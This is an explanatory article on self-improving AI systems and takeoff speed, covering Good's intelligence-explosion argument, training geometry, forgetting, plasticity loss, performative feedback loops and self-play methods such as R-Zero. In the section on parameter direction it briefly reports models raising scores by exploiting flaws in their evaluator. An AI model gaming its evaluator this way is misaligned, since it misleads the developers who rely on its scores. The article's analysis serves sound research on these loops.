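# Self-improving AI systems: why progress may stall, go in circles or change direction, and what this means for takeoff speed

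## How an AI system can take part in its own improvement

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs. Most current examples are language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. They write practice problems for themselves, grade their own answers, edit the software that surrounds them and help engineers train the next model. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". AI systems now routinely do some of this work. The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, though people still chose most of the goals.

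Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them, depends partly on whether such a loop can keep using its own gains to make further ones. A loop that stops improving after a few rounds, or returns to where it began, would not by itself produce a fast takeoff.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines improvement relative to an evaluator, which may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, another model or a person. Two evaluators can disagree about the same change, so a claim that a system improved itself is incomplete unless it specifies the evaluator.

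### What a training step does

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each word (strictly, each word fragment) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them to lower or raise a single quantity, called the objective, computed on a set of data. For a language model, the objective is usually a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty falls from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.11 at p = 0.9.

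Picture a walker on a hillside in thick fog. The walker's position stands for the current parameters, and the height of the ground for the penalty. Unable to see the valley, the walker feels which way the ground slopes underfoot, takes a short step in the steepest downward direction, and feels again. The gradient plays the part of the slope. It is a list with one entry per parameter, each recording how much the penalty would change if that parameter rose slightly. One training step is then

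new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient).

The training data determine the height of this ground, so unlike a real hillside, it changes shape when the data change. A model that writes its own training data therefore changes the slope it is descending.

Supervised fine-tuning applies this step to examples that engineers collect, which are prompts with good answers attached. Each step makes the model more likely to produce those answers. The model learns to imitate good and bad examples alike, so someone or something has to tell them apart beforehand.

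Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's attempts, not example answers to copy. The model attempts a task several times, an evaluator scores the attempts, and the training step makes the better ones more likely. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem and three pass the tests. With a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.375. In a simple version of the method, each program's weight is its score minus the average, which gives +0.625 for a pass and −0.375 for a failure. The weights determine how strongly the training step makes each attempt more or less likely. If all eight programs had passed or all eight had failed, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Training here raises a score instead of lowering an error, but the arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed.

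### One round of the loop

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into stages: the model acquires data, selects the useful part, trains on it and refines its answers in use, while automatic evaluation runs alongside. An early method called STaR illustrates most of these stages. A model might start with 10,000 mathematics problems whose final answers are known (the numbers are illustrative). It writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem. A short program compares the answers with the key, keeps the 4,000 solutions whose answers match and discards the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on those 4,000 solutions makes the model more likely to reason in the way that succeeded. The new model then tries all 10,000 problems again, and if it solves 5,000, the next round has more training data.

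People supplied the problems and the answer key, but none of the reasoning that the model learned from. Without the key, the loop could not have separated the 4,000 from the 6,000. But a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning still passes and goes into the training set, which is why, as Chen and colleagues describe, later methods also score the intermediate steps.

An AI system can also run an improvement loop without changing its own parameters. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. By April 2026, Anthropic's best model averaged a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times. This process doesn't improve Claude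 itself, and its successor benefits only if somebody uses Claude's findings to train that successor.

### What improves, and who checks

Terms such as "self-refining", "self-rewarding" and "self-evolving" cover very different ambitions. Chen and colleagues sort the field by asking what the system improves and who validates the result. Their answers to "what" fall under four headings:

| What improves | What the system does | Where the gain stays | Papers |
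|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | Redrafts an answer, adapts to a query, or edits its own tools, notes and instructions | Redrafts vanish with the task; edited tools and notes accumulate | 393 |
| The weights | Trains on data or rewards that it produced, as in STaR | In the model's parameters | 340 |
| The evaluator | Builds or strengthens the tests, judges and scoring guides | In whatever scores later work | 318 |
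| The research process | Proposes experiments, runs them, searches for new algorithms | In later systems | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The survey's clearest case of improving the research process is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs. It found faster routines for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time, and Google used the system's discoveries in its own AI infrastructure.

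Systems differ in who checks the changes. A person may review every change, as a programmer does when accepting or rejecting a model's code. An automatic signal may score the changes while people audit the outcome and decide what to release. Or the system may generate, validate and apply its changes with no human review. Nearly everything in the survey uses the second arrangement. This is better evidence about the published literature than about the leading companies, because a survey can include a company's internal work only if the company publishes it, and companies seem most likely to keep fully automatic loops secret.

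Chen and colleagues describe a system, A-Evolve-Training, that ran without human review. Over four rounds and several weeks, it handled the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model. It proposed changes to data and method, launched the runs, read the results and chose what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. Midway, its internal test score kept reaching record highs while the leaderboard score stayed flat, so the system began to count a suspiciously high internal score against a candidate. It was able to make this correction because it could not alter the leaderboard. People had also set the objective and the range of changes it could try, so it still worked under a good deal of human direction.

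### Fixed tests and rewritten tests

Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system as judged by a fixed evaluator outside it. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria for judging improvement, which leaves no fixed standard to measure against.

There are decent reasons to let the test change. A model eventually passes everything in a fixed test, or finds ways to score well without doing the task, and the test then gives no useful signal. A fixed test can also stay in use after the question it was meant to answer has stopped mattering. One system in the survey, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, therefore evolves its evaluators together with the agents they score. But a rising score alone then cannot show whether the agent has become more capable or the evaluator has drifted towards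 whatever the agent already does.

Chen and colleagues call the bounded kind "convergent", a term their own evidence does not fully support. They report experiments by Lin in which a model trained on programming problems improved and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to a success rate near zero, even though its reward came from real tests throughout. A fixed outside test lets an observer see a collapse but does not prevent it.

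### When self-improvement becomes recursive

STaR can run for twenty rounds and the procedure in round twenty will be the one from round one: sample, compare, keep, train. The model gets better at mathematics while the method for making it better stays where it was. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write a round of improvement as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾),

where X is the thing being improved at version k, Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In STaR only X changes by design. Self-improvement becomes recursive when I gets better too, so that each gain also raises the ability to make the next one.

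The two kinds of loop are hard to tell apart from outside because both keep producing better models for a while. Chen and colleagues describe an industrial case of what they call "scientific amnesia", in which a model kept the behaviours it learned through repeated training campaigns, but the process accumulated no knowledge of how to run the next campaign.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which the company says has not happened yet. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, instead requires that each successor be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, and that this continue down the line of successors. An AI could build its successor unaided and still meet only Anthropic's definition, if each generation was harder to build than the last. A laboratory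 of people and AI agents could meet Sunehag's definition with no system working alone. For predicting takeoff speed, the amount of work the next improvement takes seems more informative than whether an AI does it alone, but it does not settle the matter. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up even while each advance takes more work, provided that the amount of work available grows faster still.

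### Good's argument and its hidden premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and called it "the last invention that man need ever make". The reasoning fits into five steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine is therefore better at design than the people who built it, and can build something better than itself.
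4. What holds for this machine holds for its successor, and for the successor's successor.
5. Machine intelligence therefore climbs far beyond the human level.

The problem is in step 4, because being able to build something better does not settle how much better it will be or how long it will take to build. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made the missing premise explicit as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also showed how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might yield only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over endless generations, those gains would compound to only about 21% above the starting point. With a steady 10% gain per generation, intelligence would pass 100 times its starting level at generation 49.

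An explosion also needs the steps to come quickly, so the hidden premise has to cover the effort each gain takes as well as its size. Each gain must make the next at least as easy to achieve. Small differences in difficulty can greatly change the total time. Suppose that every generation brings a 10% gain and the first takes one month. If each later generation takes 10% less time than the one before, all 49 fit into about ten months. They take 49 months at a constant pace, and about 88 years if each takes 10% longer than the last.

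To support the thesis, Chalmers argues that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet this was the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The example also conflates intelligence with talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer and designed no computers. This criticism of the evidence seems right, but it does not show that the thesis is false over the range that matters, because Chalmers needs it to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. The disagreement depends on how the difficulty of the next improvement changes over a few dozen steps, which neither Turing's career nor the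 logic of Good's argument can settle.

Good also treats intelligence as one quantity that either rises or stops rising, but a training loop has no such quantity. Each round adjusts billions of parameters in a direction that depends on the data and scores from earlier rounds. A later round can undo part of an earlier one, or bring back an old behaviour, while the loop's own evaluator records progress every time. So before estimating speed, we need to ask whether the loop keeps moving in a consistent direction.

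## What a steady update direction is and how new data can turn it

A training step is a list of small changes, one for each parameter. For a model with only two parameters, it is an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the geometry of such arrows carries over to lists of any length. The usual measure of whether two updates a and b agree in direction is their cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

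Here a · b is the inner product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

The obvious way to check whether the update direction is steady is to compare each step with the next, but the result is hard to interpret. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine of the angle between successive gradients while training three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects. The cosines stayed near zero in the runs that ended well, and some runs that failed had high values. We can learn little from a value near zero, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

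Noise can also hide a steady drift. If every step combines the same drift, of length 1, with random noise of length 10, the cosine between successive steps is only about 0.01. But the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of that number. After 1,000 steps, the drift has length 1,000 and the noise about 316, so the cosine between one block of 1,000 steps and the next is about 0.91. A steady direction is therefore easier to detect over long stretches of training. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) takes the direction of a run from a series of merged checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

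Another approach starts from the total change. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. Subtracting a matrix's starting values from its trained values gives the change ΔW, and a standard procedure called singular value decomposition splits that change into a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies a column of numbers u by a row of numbers v, and σ gives the term's size. The terms are ordered from largest to smallest. For example, the column (2, 1) times the row (1, 3) gives a table with rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). Every row is a multiple of (1, 3), so the table is called "rank-one". A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries, but a rank-one term needs only 8,193 numbers. The first term is the leading direction of the change. If training moves steadily, this term should account for most of what training achieved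 and grow at a predictable rate.

### Movement in parameters, in scores and in aim

A model's weights can move steadily in one direction without its test scores rising or the model becoming more like what its developers wanted. People also use "direction" to mean these two kinds of change.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained the same four-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with evolution strategies. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that works much like the earlier example of the eight programs. Evolution strategies adds random noise to the weights, scores 30 noisy copies and shifts the model towards the noise that scored well. On an arithmetic puzzle, the model's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 74.5% with GRPO and to 75.1% with evolution strategies. But the two methods changed the weights in directions nearly at right angles, and the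 change from evolution strategies was 87 times as long. Hoy and colleagues found that most of the extra length came from a random walk through directions that hardly affect the task. So a rising score does not imply a steady path through the weights, and two models with the same score may have moved in unrelated directions.

Whether updates move a model toward the intended goal depends on what the score measures. A model can improve its score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, and its weights may move quite smoothly while it does so. However, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found more drift in the leading direction in such runs than in runs without this exploitation. Below, "direction" means direction in the parameters.

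### How straight reinforcement learning runs

The best-known evidence for a steady direction comes from *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The main experiments used Qwen, Llama and GLM models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics. The algorithms were PPO, RLOO, GRPO, Dr.GRPO and DAPO, which differ mainly in how they turn scores into updates. For every weight matrix, the researchers computed the total change from training, kept only its largest rank-one term, scaled that term up to the magnitude of the full change and added it to the original weights.

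These rebuilt models reached on average 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the gain, but that slightly overstates it, because they compare total accuracies and the original model could already solve some problems. If training raises accuracy from 40% to 53%, a model with 99.17% of the final accuracy has still recovered about 97% of the gain. In a DAPO run, the largest term had only 19.3% of the length of the full change before stretching, so the rest of the movement added almost nothing to accuracy.

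Supervised fine-tuning behaved quite differently, and so did distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers. The table gives accuracy on a set of mathematics problems as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Training method | What the model learns from | Largest term only | Largest 90% of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | Its own scored attempts | 100% | 100% |
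| Preference training (DPO) | Fixed pairs of better and worse answers | 62.25% | 93.25% |
| Distillation on the model's own text | A teacher's corrections to what it wrote | 56.4% | 89.25% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed example answers | 2.5% | 46.75% |
| Ordinary distillation | A teacher's fixed answers | 1.5% | 23.25% |

Cai and colleagues did not test STaR, the loop described earlier, which applies supervised fine-tuning to the model's own successful solutions. It seems plausible that STaR would fall in between, because the two methods that mix these ingredients had intermediate results. The finding about reinforcement learning may not apply to every self-improvement loop.

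If the leading direction is steady, early training should predict later training. Cai and colleagues stopped runs at 40% of their length, fitted a line relating the leading direction to accuracy, and used it to predict the final weights. They therefore claim training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping over 96% of the performance. The results look more mixed when measured by the share of the remaining improvement that the prediction supplied. With DAPO, average accuracy over six tests was 46.30% at the stopping point, 53.31% after the prediction and 53.38% after full training, so the prediction supplied 99% of the remaining improvement. The share was 66% with GRPO and 47% with RLOO.

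Another experiment was closer to self-improving AI. A four-billion-parameter model learned a simple form of poker by playing against itself, and its win rate against a separate, fixed model rose from 3% early in training to 65%. The largest terms alone gave 62%, and a prediction made 60% of the way through training gave 64%. The rules of the game stayed the same throughout, although the training opponent changed as the model improved.

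Other groups have since tested the idea. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, extended the leading direction in a straight line from the first 15–20% of a run. On a mathematics test, the three models predicted this way scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4%, against 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training. They also report that, for most matrices, a straight line explains more than 98% of the variation in the leading term's growth (R² above 0.98).

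The R² is weaker evidence of a steady direction than it seems, because a random walk also gives a high R². Each position on a random walk is the sum of all the steps so far, so late positions resemble each other and the path appears to have a main direction. With very many dimensions, the leading term of a random walk accounts for about 84% of the variation in the top five terms, and a straight line fits its growth with an R² of about 0.96. Wei and colleagues report 81.4% for a representative matrix. The successful predictions are much better evidence, since extending a random walk would not make a model better at mathematics.

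Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, examined individual weights in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In their main reinforcement learning run, R² clustered near 0.8. For supervised fine-tuning of the same model, the median was 0.426, close to the average of about 0.44 expected for a weight that wandered at random. By this measure, weights drift steadily during reinforcement learning but show no sign of doing so during supervised fine-tuning.

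Reinforcement learning's updates may be steadier because its training signal is worse. One score for a whole solution rewards every word in it, including the mistakes, so rare and subtle patterns are lost in the noise. Only patterns common to many successful answers remain after averaging, and these hardly change from one step to the next. To check this, Wang, Liu and colleagues added artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning. The median R² rose to 0.582, but fell again when they added too much noise. They ruled out small step sizes and the choice of optimiser as the main causes.

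In their mathematical analysis, the GRPO update stays close to one fixed direction as long as the model stays close to its starting point. That direction is the average gradient of the starting model's successful answers. The length of the update varies with the success rate p as √(p/(1−p)), which ranges only from 0.5 to 2 while p is between 20% and 80%. This suggests that a steady run mostly amplifies what the model could already sometimes do. The approximation may become less accurate as the model moves away from its starting point.

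The experiments show that updates follow a straight line for only part of training. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, fitted lines to the first ten checkpoints of a run and predicted the next five. For over half of the parameter updates, the prediction was worse than guessing the average. This is a harder test than fitting a line to a finished run. A curved prediction did well enough to save 37.5% of the training time. Wei and colleagues' method also fails when the line is extended too far. For one eight-billion-parameter model, a line drawn from the first 50 steps gave 86.2% accuracy when extended to step 400, 57.4% at step 750 and 22.7% at step 1,000. The model scored 73.9% before this training. Wang, Liu and colleagues handled this by alternating 20 steps of real training with 100 predicted ones. They needed 180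 real steps to reach an accuracy that otherwise took 1,100.

### How new data turns the direction

Nearly all of these runs used a fixed set of problems and a fixed way of scoring them. If the steady direction is an average over successful answers to particular problems, different problems will give a different average. A self-improving system keeps changing its data, and whether new data changes the direction of the update depends on how the new gradients relate to the old ones.

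Take a model with two parameters, and let each arrow show the direction that most improves performance on a task. For the old task it is g_old = (1, 0.2), and for the new one g_new = (−0.5, 1). The old task calls for raising the first parameter and the new task for lowering it. Their inner product is

1 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.3,

and their cosine is about −0.26, so switching to the new data turns the update by about 105 degrees. A small step changes performance on a task by roughly the inner product of the step with that task's arrow. A step of 0.1 along g_new gains about 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 on the new task and loses about 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 on the old one. Researchers call this gradient conflict. With a positive inner product, learning the new task would have helped the old one.

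There are several ways to soften the conflict:

| Update | Direction | Step size | Change on old task | Change on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | (−0.5, 1) | 0.1 | −0.030 | +0.125 |
| New data only, smaller step | (−0.5, 1) | 0.05 | −0.015 | +0.063 |
| Half old data, half new | (0.25, 0.6) | 0.1 | +0.037 | +0.048 |
| New data, with the conflicting part removed | (−0.21, 1.06) | 0.1 | 0 | +0.116 |

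Mixing in old data makes the old tasks improve instead of getting worse, but the new task improves less than half as fast. Removing the conflicting part of the update, by subtracting just enough of g_old to bring the inner product to zero, seems to prevent the harm here with little slowdown on the new task. But it protects only the old tasks whose gradients the developer has measured, and a real model has thousands of abilities that nobody lists. A smaller step reduces the harm to old tasks and the gain on the new one in the same proportion, but only if the step is short enough that the loss surface is nearly linear. Over longer steps the surface curves, and the extra damage grows with the square of the step size, so many small steps can do less harm than a few large ones.

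### Forgetting and what it costs to prevent it

A model forgets when training on something new makes it worse at something it could already do. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this in models with seven to eight billion parameters, trained on several tasks in sequence. The standard measure is the average change in score on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence. With plain supervised fine-tuning, it was −13.93 points for the worst-affected model.

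The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes some earlier data into the new training. With a 1% replay budget, a tuned version of ordinary replay cut the loss to a little over 4 points. Replaying answers that the model itself had generated cut it to 2.29 points, and a 10% budget left a loss of 0.65. So in these experiments, a small amount of old data greatly reduced the loss. However, the developer has to keep that data and use part of each run to train on it. The choice of data also matters, since replaying low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay.

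A model's performance can drop for reasons other than forgetting. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained their speech models on 250,000 recordings in five dialects and kept testing them on Mandarin. At a medium step size, errors on both Mandarin and the dialects rose sharply within the first few updates. Two of the three models quickly recovered and learned the dialects, but their Mandarin stayed worse than before. When the researchers guided the early updates of these two models along a path that avoided the collapse, the Mandarin still got worse later on, so the early disruption and the slow forgetting were separate processes. The training objective barely changed during the collapse, so anyone watching only that number would have missed it.

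Taking smaller steps is another remedy, and possibly an underrated one. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used supervised fine-tuning with various settings to train a seven-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tools. The settings that gave the best tool-use score badly damaged the model's general abilities. With smaller steps and fewer examples averaged in each, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on tests of general ability. The same thing happened when the model learned chemistry first and tool use second. With aggressive settings, it reached 64.26% on tool use but lost much of its chemistry, while with gentler settings it learned both.

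Finding gentle settings takes work, because somebody has to train several versions and test each one on old abilities as well as the new task. Joshi and colleagues show that testing a small sample of the old abilities is usually enough to choose well. But an automated loop that chose settings by the score on the newest task would have picked the version that forgot the most.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

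Many researchers think that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and several experiments support this view. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two methods by training a three-billion-parameter model to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind the model's existing abilities, but the model learned the new task more slowly. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another. They forgot little with reinforcement learning but a great deal with supervised fine-tuning.

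The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning is "on-policy", meaning that the model trains on text it has just produced. This training makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less so, but doesn't pull the model towards text it would never have written. Supervised fine-tuning does whenever the examples come from elsewhere, and the problem can arise even if those examples are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which every example is right but also has a particular style. Fitting the style shifts the boundary between answers, so some that were right become wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness doesn't favour one style over another, and it avoids the damage in this mathematical model.

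Joshi and colleagues dispute that on-policy training makes the difference. They retested a case where earlier researchers had found especially heavy forgetting, in which an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned to answer general-knowledge questions. With better settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task, and the model kept essentially all of its old abilities. They also tested an on-policy method called self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. It worked across a wider range of settings than supervised fine-tuning, but it too caused heavy forgetting when they chose the settings only by performance on the new task.

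This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that supervised fine-tuning necessarily causes forgetting. The other experiments still support a weaker claim, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting at the settings people normally use. This may be partly because reinforcement learning changes the model less. Cai and colleagues measured an average change of 0.01 per weight matrix for DAPO and 10.75 for supervised fine-tuning.

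However, the harm an update does depends on its direction as well as its distance. A very long move in directions that barely affect the model's behavior can do less harm than a short move in a direction that affects it more. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in a row, and evolution strategies moved the weights about 94 times as far as GRPO did. The model trained with evolution strategies lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO version gained 0.8. But on a test of following instructions, the evolution strategies version gained 2.2 points and the GRPO version lost 1.3.

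### Losing the ability to learn

A model may also gradually lose its ability to learn new material, whether or not it remembers the old. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. They have known about it in small networks for over twenty years but have had few tests of it in language models trained on real text.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports such a test on eight models with 5 to 314 million parameters. Each model read five billion tokens (word fragments) of English, then as much Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started again with fresh English text, for up to 48 cycles. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy so that Vietnamese would be equally new each time.

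At first, the larger models learned Vietnamese slightly faster with each cycle, presumably because knowing other languages helped. Eventually every model learned it more slowly. The two smallest began to slow right after the first cycle. The 83-million-parameter model began to slow after the seventh, when it had read 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per parameter.

So larger models train for longer before they decline, but the delay grows more slowly than model size. If developers lengthen training in proportion to size, larger models will come closer to the point of decline. This assumes that the pattern continues far beyond 314 million parameters, and it may well not hold for today's leading models, which are much bigger.

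Replay is unlikely to solve this problem. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found loss of plasticity when they trained models on a constant mixture of languages, which amounts to replaying everything continuously. They saw weights grow and parts of the network go inactive, but could not identify a single cause. Until somebody does, the safest remedy is to train each successor from fresh weights. This requires a full training run per generation, and leaves the training data as the only way to transfer what the old model learned.

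## When the system changes the data it learns from

In the examples of gradient conflict above, the update changed direction when a developer switched the data. A self-improving system can also change the direction of its own updates, because the model from one round writes, selects or grades the data for the next. Ordinary training minimises L(θ; D), where L is the objective, θ is the model's parameters and D is a fixed dataset. When the model shapes its own data, the objective becomes L(θ; D(θ)), where D(θ) is the data that result from using a model with parameters θ.

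Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the mathematics with quite different systems in mind. Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably default on a loan. The bank charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. They call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The usual way to cope is to retrain on the latest data, put the new model to use and repeat:

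θ_next = the θ that minimises L(θ; D(θ_now)).

A model is a stable point if it is already the best fit to the data it brings about, so retraining returns the same model. Another model may still have a lower error. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With a moderate amount of feedback, the stable model might predict heads at 75%, and heads would come up 75% of the time. If a model instead predicts 83%, heads comes up only 77% of the time, but the average error is slightly lower because overstating the bias makes the coin more predictable.

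Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the objective, so a larger γ means that moving away from the best parameters worsens the objective more. β is how fast the gradient can change as the parameters or data change. Retraining two models multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, each retraining brings the models closer together, so repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

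Perdomo and colleagues also found that if any one of the conditions fails, there are cases in which retraining never settles. A language model doesn't meet the conditions, since many different settings of its weights fit the data about equally well. The theorem then guarantees nothing, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, but it doesn't predict failure either.

### A model with one parameter

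The possible outcomes already appear in a model with a single number θ. Suppose that using the model produces data with the value 1 + bθ, where b is the strength of the feedback. The squared error is smallest when θ equals that value, so each retraining gives

θ_next = 1 + bθ.

| b | θ over successive rounds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, … | Settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, … | Overshoots, then settles at 0.67 |
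| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Alternates for ever |
| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, … | The swings grow |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, … | Runs away in one direction |

Each update is b times the one before, so a negative b reverses the direction every round. Traffic forecasts have a negative b, because drivers avoid the roads where the forecast predicts congestion. Recommendations tend to have a positive b, because people click on what the system shows them. For this error measure, γ equals β, so Perdomo and colleagues' condition becomes |b| < 1, which agrees with the table.

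In the row for b = −1, each retraining brings the error of θ on the latest data down to zero. An evaluator who looked only at the current data would record an improvement every round, even though the model was only moving back and forth between two values.

Taking smaller steps stops the overshooting. If the model moves only halfway to its new target each time, the case b = −1.2 settles at 0.45. The case b = 1.2 still runs away, but more slowly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large values can make both cases settle. With a penalty of strength c, the update becomes (1 + bθ)/(1 + c), which settles whenever |b| < 1 + c. The penalty also moves the resting point, which for b = −1.2 and c = 1 is 0.31 instead of 0.45.

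The constant 1 in this update is the part of the data that does not depend on the model, and Hardt calls it the stable signal. When the model has many parameters and the feedback has the same simple form, the penalised model ends up pointing in the direction of this signal, however strong the feedback is. Hardt applies the same idea to language models trained on a mixture of fresh human text and their own output. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by a tenth per round, so about 90% of it is gone after 22 rounds. This assumes unlimited data and perfect fitting.

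Reaching a stable point is good for the bank because it can stop retraining, but for a system that is supposed to keep improving, a stable point means progress has stopped. Such a system needs a target that keeps moving away at a pace it can follow, and self-play is an attempt to build one.

### How R-Zero writes its own questions

Self-play for language models has two learners, a questioner and a solver, and training either one changes the data for the other. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence theory to situations like this, where several learners affect each other's data. Its conditions reduce to those of Perdomo and colleagues when there is only one learner.

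Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a widely copied system of this kind. Questioner and solver start as copies of the same model. The questioner writes a mathematics problem, and the solver, which stays frozen during this stage, answers it ten times. There is no answer key, so the most common answer stands in for the correct one. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the questioner's reward is

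1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree, 0.8 when six out of ten do, and 0.2 when nine do. The reason for aiming at 50% is the one that came up with the eight programs: a solver learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same score.

After five training steps, the researchers freeze the questioner and have it write 8,000 questions. They keep those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and train the solver for 15 steps to give the majority answer to each. The questioner then trains against the improved solver, and the cycle repeats. Three rounds raised the average mathematics score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 6.5 points, but further rounds eventually lowered the score.

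*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on the same loop for questions about images, but replaces the 50% reward on the grounds that it measures only how confused the solver is.

### How the questioner's update can go out of date

R-Zero's questioner is always aiming at the solver's current level, and that level changes as soon as the solver trains. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, proved that an update which improves the questioner's aim today can worsen it tomorrow. Their proof uses a simplified model in which each question has a difficulty τ and the solver has an ability φ. The probability of a correct answer is

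σ(φ − τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(φ − τ))),

which is 50% when difficulty equals ability. The questioner's score is −|success − ½|, so it does best at τ = φ.

| Difficulty | Success at ability 0 | Distance from 50% | Success at ability 0.5 | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45.0% | 5.0 points | 57.4% | 7.4 points |
| 0.3 | 42.6% | 7.4 points | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| 0.4 | 40.1% | 9.9 points | 52.5% | 2.5 points |

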